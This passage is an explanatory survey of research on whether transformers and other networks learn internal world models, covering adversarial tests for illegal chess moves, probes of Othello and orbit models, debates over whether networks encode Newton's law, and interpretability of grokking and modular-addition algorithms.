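*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a similar example to explain Gold's result, but studies an easier task in which the learner only has to produce new members of the set and, after some point, never make a mistake. In the integer example, the learner can always add one to the largest number so far. This strategy is sound but not complete, since it never produces a smaller number. The paper proves that some algorithm can do this task for any countable list of infinite languages. The general case is harder because legal examples never contradict a rule that is too permissive. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that a learner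 that adopts the first candidate language consistent with its examples can get stuck on one that contains the true language plus some invalid strings.

The theory is only a rough guide to chess. Gold's result concerns an opponent who chooses the order of the examples, so it does not rule out learning every legal move from random games, where each legal move has a fair chance of appearing. The positive result does not make soundness practical either. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of examples required can be infeasible even for languages that a finite automaton recognises. Researchers are still studying how much of a language a generator can be guaranteed to cover, for example in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026).

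### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

A single illegal move proves that a model is unsound, so researchers can search for one. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) reports such a search on 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each. The researchers used six datasets: 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from Lichess. They trained four models on each dataset. One learned ordinary next-token prediction, and another learned to spread its probability evenly over all the pieces that could move, then over all the legal destinations of the chosen piece. The other two used these objectives with a linear probe for the board, trained together with the model.

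Each model then played Black in 1,000 games against each of five opponents, which made only legal moves. The games began with ten moves from the training data (counting each player's turn as one move), and the model always played its most probable move. It failed if it made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game had ended. The table gives the results for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games.

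| How the opponent chooses among its legal moves | Games in which the model failed |
|---|---|
| The move the model considers most likely | 17.2% |
| The move the model considers least likely (the adversarial detours of the taxi study) | 51.6% |
| The move that causes the largest error in the board probe | 54.1% |
| At random | 67.3% |
| The move after which an illegal reply is most likely | 97.2% |

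The last opponent looks one move ahead. For each legal move a after the sequence s, it finds the illegal reply b to which the model M gives the highest probability, and then plays the move for which this probability is greatest:

a* = argmax over a ∈ W(s) of [ max over b ∉ W(sa) of M(b | sa) ]

Suppose the opponent is playing White and has three legal moves. The model's most likely illegal reply has a probability of 2% after the first move, 30% after the second and 5% after the third, so the opponent plays the second. If the model's most probable reply is still legal, the game continues and the opponent repeats the search on its next turn.

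A variant sums the probabilities of all the illegal replies instead of using only the largest. The next table compares the failures it caused with the share of moves that were legal in ordinary unseen games.

| Training games | Next token: legal moves | Next token: games failed | All legal moves: legal moves | All legal moves: games failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.3% | 100.0% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
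| Random, 2 million | 99.1% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86% | 99.4% | 99.85% | 96.7% |
| High-quality, 500,000 | 96.4% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77% | 64.4% | 99.91% | 98.5% |
| Human, 16 million | 99.85% | 48.1% | 99.98% | 95.1% |

The twelve models trained on the three largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time, but none was sound. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 models built on another transformer design, LLaMA. The opponent that sought illegal replies was again always the most effective.

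Small error rates add up over a game, which explains part of the contrast. Against the random opponent, the next-token model trained on 10 million random games made about 53 moves per game. If each move had a 99.86% chance of being legal, about 7% of games would contain an illegal move, and 9.3% did. Many of the other failures were wrong predictions that the game had ended. Against the opponent that sought illegal replies, the model made only about 26 moves per game, so about 4% of games should have contained an illegal move, but 44.5% did. This opponent therefore found positions where the model was much less reliable than usual.

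The high failure rates of the models trained on all legal moves need a different explanation. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many models failed soon after that point. A model trained to treat all legal moves alike isn't trained to prefer moves that end the game. Against the random opponent, the all-legal-moves model trained on human games lasted an average of 132 moves after the opening and failed in 91.4% of games. The next-token model trained on the same games lasted only 50 moves, probably because it soon checkmated its opponent, and failed in 10.7%. Much of the difference may therefore come from game length. A failure at move 151 shows that the model is unsound, but it is weak evidence about whether the model learned how the pieces move.

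### Random openings

The next-token model trained on human games looked the most robust. Even the opponent that chose moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible beat it in only about 39% of games. But all of these games began with moves from the model's training data, so Balogh and Jelasity tested it again after openings made of random legal moves.

| Opening | Failures against the random opponent | Failures against the opponent seeking illegal replies |
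|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 10.7% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The random openings were both longer and less familiar, and longer games are harder to track. Using 60-move openings from human games would have separated the two effects. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, included a control of this kind in a related experiment. They trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on 10 million human games to output the whole position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. Their largest models got the position exactly right 99.95–99.99% of the time on new human games, and 96.6–99.0% of the time on random games of the same lengths. Unfamiliar play is therefore harder to track even at equal length, although the gap was smaller for larger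 models. Length also matters, since one recurrent network scored 98.7% on the random games of matched length but only 61.2% on the original random games, many of which were longer.

Random openings can also affect a model in ways unrelated to the rules. Karvonen found that chess models estimate how strong the players are, and a probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as played by weak players. The larger model's win rate against Stockfish's lowest level fell from 69.6% to 16.7% after 20 random moves, and rose to 43.2% when Karvonen added a "high skill" direction to its activations. The drop evidently came partly from imitating weak players and partly from difficulty with the position. Imitation is less likely to explain the illegal moves, because weak players' games on Lichess contain only legal ones.

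### Illegal moves and bad moves

A chess model trained on expert games, like the Othello network trained on championship games, can give terrible moves the same near-zero probability as illegal ones. This does no harm in a familiar position, because a good move stands out and good moves are legal. After 60 random moves, there may be no familiar good move, and the model has to choose among moves it never learned to tell apart. Balogh and Jelasity offer a similar explanation for why the model trained on human games seemed so robust at first.

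Training on all the legal moves keeps a model from confusing bad moves with illegal ones, but calculating the targets requires knowing the rules, which is possible for chess but not for most data. This confusion is also only part of the problem, because random games include many bad moves, yet the next-token models trained on them failed more often than the one trained on human games.

Human games also make it less clear what counts as a failure. About 70% of the Lichess games ended early, mostly because a player resigned, the players agreed to a draw or someone ran out of time. The model trained on human games failed in 28.7% of games when its opponent played the moves to which the model gave the highest probability. Illegal moves accounted for 3.0 percentage points of these failures, and predictions that the game had ended accounted for 21.2 points. Such a prediction may be reasonable just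 after a blunder, because a player may resign.

A model trained on expert moves can do much better if it does not have to track the board. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, gave a transformer the current position and trained it to choose Stockfish's best move. They removed from the training data positions that can arise only when a pawn becomes another piece, such as those with three white queens. The model still made legal moves in 97.2% of positions with extra pieces, and in 90.2% of artificial positions with up to 15 white knights. In full games of Chess960, which starts with the back-row pieces shuffled, 99.4% of its moves were legal. This suggests that much of the other models' difficulty comes from working out the position from the moves. But Mészáros and colleagues did not search for positions that would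 make their model fail, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### Whether the models use the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity also questioned whether the board state that a probe reads from a model affects the model's moves. If illegal moves came from errors in that board state, an opponent that confused the probe should cause many of them. Their probe-based opponent raised the probe's error rate, but was often less effective than random play at causing illegal moves. Training the probe together with the model made the probe almost perfect on the larger datasets, but hardly improved soundness. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the failure rate against the strongest opponent went from 97.2% to 97.6%.

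They then took the illegal moves made against the probe-based opponent and checked whether each would have been legal on the probe's board. For the next-token model trained on human games, only 19.3% would have been, and with joint training only 2.3%. The probe's board usually ruled out the move that the model made. (The paper's main text describes these percentages the other way round, but its argument fits the wording of the table's caption, which this account follows.)

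Finally, Balogh and Jelasity used gradients to find the direction in which a small change to a model's final-layer activations would most increase the probe's error, and the direction in which it would most increase the error in predicting the next token. The average cosine similarity of the two directions was between 0 and 0.034 for every model (0 means a right angle), so the two tasks seemed to rely on separate parts of the activations.

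This is weak evidence, because nearly right angles are normal in a space with many dimensions. The activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about ±1/√768 ≈ ±0.036. Random cosines would mostly cancel out when averaged over many positions, so an average of 0.034 may even reflect a slight real overlap. A low cosine is also compatible with a model that uses the board. Suppose each of the 64 squares has its own direction, all at right angles to one another, and the probe's error depends equally on all of them. A prediction that depended on just one square would have a cosine of 1/√64 = 0.125 with the probe's direction, and less if it also depended on strategy.

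The choice of layer matters even more. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, whose activations the model converts directly into a prediction. By then, earlier layers may already have used the board to select a move. Karvonen could read the board best at layer 6 of the 8-layer model and layer 12 of the 16-layer one. When Karvonen deleted a piece by editing one layer of the smaller model, the share of moves that were legal on the altered board depended strongly on the layer:

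| Edited layer | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Without any edit, the figure was 41.0%. Editing the last layer therefore had almost no effect, as expected from Balogh and Jelasity's results. Editing the middle of the network changed the moves as intended.

The illegal moves that the probe's board ruled out are harder to dismiss, but a model can use the right board and still apply a rule wrongly. The most common errors included attempts to move a piece that could not move, for example because it was blocked or the player had to respond to a check. The transformer that Mészáros and colleagues trained made similar mistakes even though it was given the correct position. In a set of unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, all of which moved a piece shielding its own king.

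Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have "no causal role in next token prediction" in most of their models. Their evidence supports this for the copy of the board in the last layer, and joint training may have improved only that copy. The evidence does not rule out that earlier layers use the board, and Karvonen's edits suggest that they do, at least in a smaller transformer trained on the same collection of human games.

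## Planetary orbits and Newton's law of gravitation

In Othello and chess, the hidden state is a board. For a planet in orbit, it consists of a few continuous quantities, namely the planet's position and velocity and the masses of the planet and its star. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Someone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict where it will go, but the ellipse does not explain the motion or apply to anything else. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a force

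F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law applies to tides, falling objects and spacecraft. A network could predict orbits well by fitting ellipses, calculating forces or using some other method.

Accurate predictions may not show which force is acting. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like force proportional to distance. If both cause an acceleration of 1 at distance 1, an object moving at speed 1 follows the same circle under either force, so even an endless, perfect recording would not distinguish them. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 would distinguish them, because its acceleration is then 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force. A recording of varied ellipses would also rule out the spring-like force,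 but a network could still learn to continue the ellipses without calculating a force.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the taxi study, tested this on simulated orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as tokens, so the network predicted positions as a language model predicts words. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planets stayed still.

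To find out what the network had learned besides predicting positions, the researchers looked at its inductive bias on new tasks. Given only a few examples, a network that has learned to track the state should favour rules that depend on the state. The inductive bias probe tests this as follows:

1. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the true state, for example by randomly assigning 0 or 1 to each state.
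2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the task, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples.
3. Record the copy's answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with many new tasks, starting from the original network each time.
5. Check how often pairs of inputs get the same answer.

The probe uses two scores instead of accuracy, because the examples allow several answers for states they do not include. R-IB (for "respecting state") is how often two inputs with the same state get the same answer. D-IB (for "distinguishing state") is how often two inputs with different states get different answers.

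Suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line and can move left, move right or stay. The table shows the answers that four fine-tuned copies gave for three sequences of moves.

| Moves | Final position | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two sequences end at the same position and get the same answer in three of the four tasks, so R-IB is 0.75. The third sequence gets a different answer from the first in one task and from the second in two, so D-IB is 3/8, or 0.375.

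A perfect learner would have a D-IB of only about 0.5, because random tasks give two different states the same answer half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect. Both scores are necessary because a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB, and one that answered at random would give different states different answers as often as a perfect learner does.

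Orbits have infinitely many states, so the researchers used a continuous version of the probe. Each of 100 invented tasks was to predict a weighted sum of the six numbers that make up the state, and each training set had 100 examples. The researchers compared the fine-tuned transformers with an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly. When the oracle gave similar answers for two inputs, the transformers should have too. Instead, the transformers often gave similar answers for very different states, and they often gave different answers when the states were similar.

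This comparison favors the oracle, which received the planet's mass. A planet's acceleration is F/m₁ = Gm₂/r², so its path hardly depends on its own mass, and the transformer had almost no way to work that mass out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this in a follow-up that used pairs of bodies with similar masses, which do affect each other's motion. They gave the network two answers from every trajectory before testing it on the rest, and it still did poorly.

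### Five false laws of gravitation

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from about 9,000 simulated systems and looked for a formula that described its predictions.

For this, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search combines variables (here m₁, m₂ and r) with operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, keeps the formulas that fit best, and penalises long ones. They ran it on five samples, which they called galaxies, each containing 1,000 predictions.

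| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle that used the true state. The search can therefore find the law when predictions follow it, and the transformer's predictions did not follow it.

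Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This conclusion is harder to accept, because the samples were drawn at random from the same test set and all the predictions came from one fine-tuned network. The formulas more likely differ because of the search, which returns a formula even if no short one fits. For instance, the formula for galaxy 2 is practically constant because no planet in the simulation had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

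The researchers also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force magnitude at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. However, the prompt labelled the numbers "outcomes" and didn't say they were forces, so the models had to recognise the quantity as well as calculate it.

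### Positions on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues applied the two scores to five network designs, including the newer Mamba and Mamba-2, which update a state at each step, as recurrent networks do. They trained some networks to predict moves on a line with five positions and others to predict moves in randomly played Othello games. The trained networks' top predictions were always legal on the line and legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. The table shows how training on next-token prediction changed the scores.

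| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

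On the line, training improved both scores for every design except the transformer, whose D-IB fell. In Othello, training left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB. By this measure, learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer more likely to rely on the board in a new task.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. The researchers trained the networks to answer three ordinary questions about the board, such as whether Black or White has more discs. Pretraining on Othello moves raised the transformer's accuracy on that question from 75.4% to 95.6%, and its accuracy on whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half from 85.5% to 96.5%. The pretrained network had evidently learned something useful about the board, as the earlier edits to Othello-GPT's activations also suggest. The results may conflict because the probe's tasks give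 every board an arbitrary label, so knowing the colour of each disc helps only if the network also treats the whole arrangement as a single item.

Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better probe scores also did better on the three questions. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, omitting the sign. Correlations calculated from the published scores of all ten networks are almost exactly the same size but negative, so networks with higher ratios did worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained simple recurrent network. Its scores resemble those of random guessing, but its D-IB of 0.99 makes its ratio about 23, while no other network's ratio exceeds 5. So these results do not show that the probe predicts how well a network will adapt to useful tasks.

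The researchers also investigated what the networks rely on instead of the full state. They hypothesized next-token coarsening, in which a network groups together states with the same legal next moves. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 would form one group because all three moves are legal there, and each end would be its own group.

To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. For the Othello transformer, the scores were 0.46 and 0.63. The first score was lower for all five designs in both settings, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the board, it also often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. Othello boards with the same legal moves may be similar in other ways too, so the line is the cleaner test. On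 the line, the transformer's scores were closer together (0.63 and 0.71). It tended to merge positions with the same legal moves but did not treat them as identical, since its score for them was far above 0.

### Why two past positions are enough

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit transformer failed because of how Vafa and colleagues designed it. Dividing coordinates into 7,000 bins hides which bins are neighbours. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, called an embedding, and the network has to learn the order of the bins from data. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear map from the trained network's embeddings to the true coordinates, the R² was only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

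In smaller experiments, fewer bins or more data improved the map. Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and trained transformers on continuous coordinates. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet crashed into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct these errors, and it then predicted orbits better than the best network with bins.

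This still did not produce a precise encoding of the force. The last change limited how many past positions the network could use. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the force and the parameters of the ellipse from the activations.

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The first network is called Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, probably because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise.

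Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines acceleration. Let **r**(t) be the planet's position, **v** its velocity, **a** its acceleration and Δ the time between observations. For a small Δ,

**r**(t + Δ) ≈ **r**(t) + **v**Δ + ½**a**Δ²

**r**(t − Δ) ≈ **r**(t) − **v**Δ + ½**a**Δ²

Adding the two equations cancels the velocity:

**r**(t + Δ) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δ) + **a**Δ²

Liu and colleagues used the same star in every system, in units where G times its mass is 1, so **a** = −**r**/r³. The current and previous positions therefore determine the next one. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1, with Δ = 0.2 as in their simulations. If it is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987), the formula gives

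2 × (1, 0) − (0.9801, −0.1987) + 0.04 × (−1, 0) = (0.9799, 0.1987)

The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Without the force term, the formula would give (1.0199, 0.1987), which is on the straight line through the previous two positions. A network given only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the force term, but one given 100 positions can use the shape of the past orbit instead.

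### How far the reply goes

Liu and colleagues make a good case that the design of a network affects which quantities it encodes. But they measured this with linear probes and did not repeat the transfer test that the original network failed, so their Newtonian network might also fail to use the force when fine-tuned on a new task. They speculate that such a network would generalise better to unfamiliar situations. Yuan and Liu's release from rest would be one way to test this.

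Their task was also easier because the star was fixed, so the planet's current position completely determined the force. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) recommends comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is how well simple inputs already predict the quantity, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input can predict it. If the current position counts as the simple input, the floor and the ceiling are both 1, so no probe score could show that the network had inferred anything hidden.

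The force reading is still informative, because a linear probe could not have calculated the force from the position alone. For circular orbits with the range of sizes in these simulations, the best linear function of position accounts for only about 28% of the variation in each component of the force, so the network must have done most of the calculation. However, the formula above shows that the force components are nearly a weighted sum of three successive positions. If the activations contain the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, a linear probe can recover these components however the network made its prediction. This argument does not explain why Liu and colleagues could also read the force's magnitude accurately.

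Vafa and colleagues simulated stars with between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's mass. A network given only two positions could not predict those orbits precisely, because a planet can pass through the same two points at the same times around a light star or a heavy one, and the heavier star will bend its path more. The network would need at least a third position to measure the bending and work out the star's mass. Half of the original sequences also had six months between observations. A planet orbiting a Sun-like star at 0.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun completes about three orbits in that time, so the small-step formula would be useless.

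### Reading the force without fine-tuning

In a second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) conclude that the original kind of network had encoded the physics and that the test's fine-tuning overwrote it. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the network's activations without changing its weights. On unfamiliar systems, the probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the network after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made speed and distance harder to read from the activations.

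Their fine-tuning data followed the original solar system experiment and contained only stars of one mass, while the original training data covered a wide range of masses. A network fine-tuned on such narrow data could easily fail on other stars. But this cannot explain all of the original failure, because the symbolic regression experiment used thousands of systems with varied stars and still did not recover the law.

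The evidence that the network had encoded Newton's law is also incomplete. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on their probe's predictions, the best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term. The 1/r² part did not include either mass, although the true force is proportional to both. The simplest formula was 1/(1/r + 1.16), which wrongly makes the force grow with distance. A rough approximation that does not follow the law could also produce a correlation of 0.91.

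Even a very high correlation with a physical quantity can be misleading. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) studied networks that predict video of a swinging pendulum. In each of three trained networks, a search for quantities that stayed constant found one whose correlation with the pendulum's energy was 0.967–0.975. But the same search found one with a correlation of 0.908 in an untrained network.

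Bao therefore ran two further tests. In networks trained on a pendulum that gradually lost energy, the search found no comparable constant. The second test used the original networks, whose energy-like quantity drifted when they predicted many frames ahead. Correcting the drift in the activations reduced the prediction error by 2.9–3.5%, whereas random corrections of the same kind typically increased it by 54%. This is modest evidence that the networks' predictions depend on the quantity, though for one of the three networks some random corrections worked better. Neither reply about orbits includes a similar intervention on the encoded force.

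### Checking the predicted changes

Another approach is to test whether a network's internal state changes as it should over time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different true states must have different activations, and predicting the next activations must give the same result as observing the next real state and encoding it. If z is the current activations, a the action taken and f̂ the network's prediction rule, the second condition is

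f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁

Their score, latent rollout consistency, is the R² between the activations a network predicts several steps ahead and those it computes from the real observations at that later step. It requires no fine-tuning, so the objection about overwriting does not apply. It should be combined with a probe for the state, because activations that never changed would be easy to predict.

In a simple demonstration of what a probe alone can miss, the researchers used the true state of a simulated cart balancing a pole as the activations and added noise to the rule for predicting the next state. A probe still read the current state perfectly, but the predictions got worse as the noise increased. Similarly, an orbit network could encode the correct force at every moment without using it correctly to predict the planet's motion.

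Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three existing systems that learn to control simulated objects. One of them, TD-MPC2, had a consistency of 97.4% ten steps ahead on the cart and pole when it received the true state, but 29.6% when it received images. Its controller could still perform the task from images, so success at a task doesn't show that a system's predictions are good.

Part of the problem was that a single image does not show velocity. Supplying the true velocities raised the consistency with images to 80.8%. The form of the input also mattered. The researchers scrambled the true state with a function that preserved all the information, and with two or more layers of scrambling, a system called LeWM could no longer perform the task. This supports Liu and colleagues' point about the bins, since a network can receive all the information it needs and still fail to learn the dynamics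 if the coordinates are in an awkward form.

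## How networks add numbers

A probe can find a force or a board position in a network's activations, but it doesn't show how the network calculated it. Researchers try to recover the calculation by reverse engineering the network, which means working out what each part contributes to the answer. They have come closest to doing this completely for small networks that add numbers.

Much of this work uses modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. The sum a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For example, 40 + 90 modulo 113 is 17, the remainder after dividing 130 by 113.

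### Memorising first and generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol that carried no information about its digits or size. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took almost a million steps to do as well on the other half, with very little improvement in the first 100,000. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking". Anyone who tested the network on held-out examples after 10,000 steps would have correctly concluded that it had memorised its training examples, but might have wrongly assumed that it could never learn to generalise.

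Networks took longer to generalise when they had less training data. For one operation, when the training set was about 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median training time by 40–50%. Networks trained with weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every step, needed less than half as much data to generalise as networks trained with most other changes. For some operations, the networks never generalised in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training data, even when trained on 95% of the table.

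Because the symbols are arbitrary, some operations are indistinguishable in the data. Multiplication modulo 97, with zero excluded, has the same table as addition modulo 96 except for the names of the symbols. A network trained on that table has learned both operations equally well.

### The clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. They then worked out its algorithm from its weights and activations.

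The network places each number on several circles. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then compares the result with every possible answer c:

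cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score for c is a weighted sum of this cosine over the five circles, and the network's answer is the c with the highest score. When a = 40, b = 90 and c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns on every circle and every cosine is 1. The table shows the scores for three possible answers if all the circles are weighted equally.

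| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On the first circle, 25 is next to the right answer, 17, and scores 0.998, almost as much as 17 does. The network therefore needs the other circles to rule out 25.

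This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed the frequency of a single circle. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with values from fitted formulas, the error rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. Removing the five frequencies from the output scores reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing everything else cut its error by 70%. This is strong evidence that the description is nearly complete, because leaving out something the network needed would have made its predictions worse.

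### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured the network's error when it used only the five frequencies, and its error on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies. A memorised table should not depend on those five frequencies in particular, so removing them should increase the error only slightly until the network starts to use the clock algorithm.

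| Phase | Passes through the data | Error using only the five frequencies | Error on training pairs without them | Error on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

The network had therefore built most of the algorithm before its accuracy on new pairs jumped, which happened when it lost the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, since the clock algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised table. Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or another form of regularisation, a change to training that discourages memorisation. But weight decay can't be the only possible cause, because Power and colleagues trained their division network for a million steps without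 it.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the size of the starting weights controls whether grokking happens. This fits the parity experiments, where smaller starting weights helped the network find a general rule.

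Researchers could define the two error measures only after they had found the finished algorithm, and even then they could not predict when the jump would come.

### Two algorithms with perfect accuracy

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. One network, an ordinary one-layer transformer, used the clock algorithm. The other had the same design except that its attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both networks learned to place the numbers on circles and were perfectly accurate.

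The second network takes the midpoint between the points for a and b instead of adding their angles. The direction of the midpoint from the centre depends on a + b, so the network can work out the answer from which "pizza slice" the midpoint falls in. The distance from the centre depends on a − b, which adds a factor to the score for each answer:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This factor is close to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums differ (8 and 10). The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain values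 of a − b, as the formula predicts. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

When the researchers isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the second network's output scores and the clock formula explained about 75%. If they had tried only the clock formula, they could easily have taken 75% as reasonable support for it. Testing an explanation therefore requires comparing it with plausible alternatives, as well as checking that it fits well.

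Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored attention, networks switched abruptly from pizza to clock. They suggest this is because the clock algorithm must multiply two numbers, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the other layers calculate easily. Many networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the perfectly accurate one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

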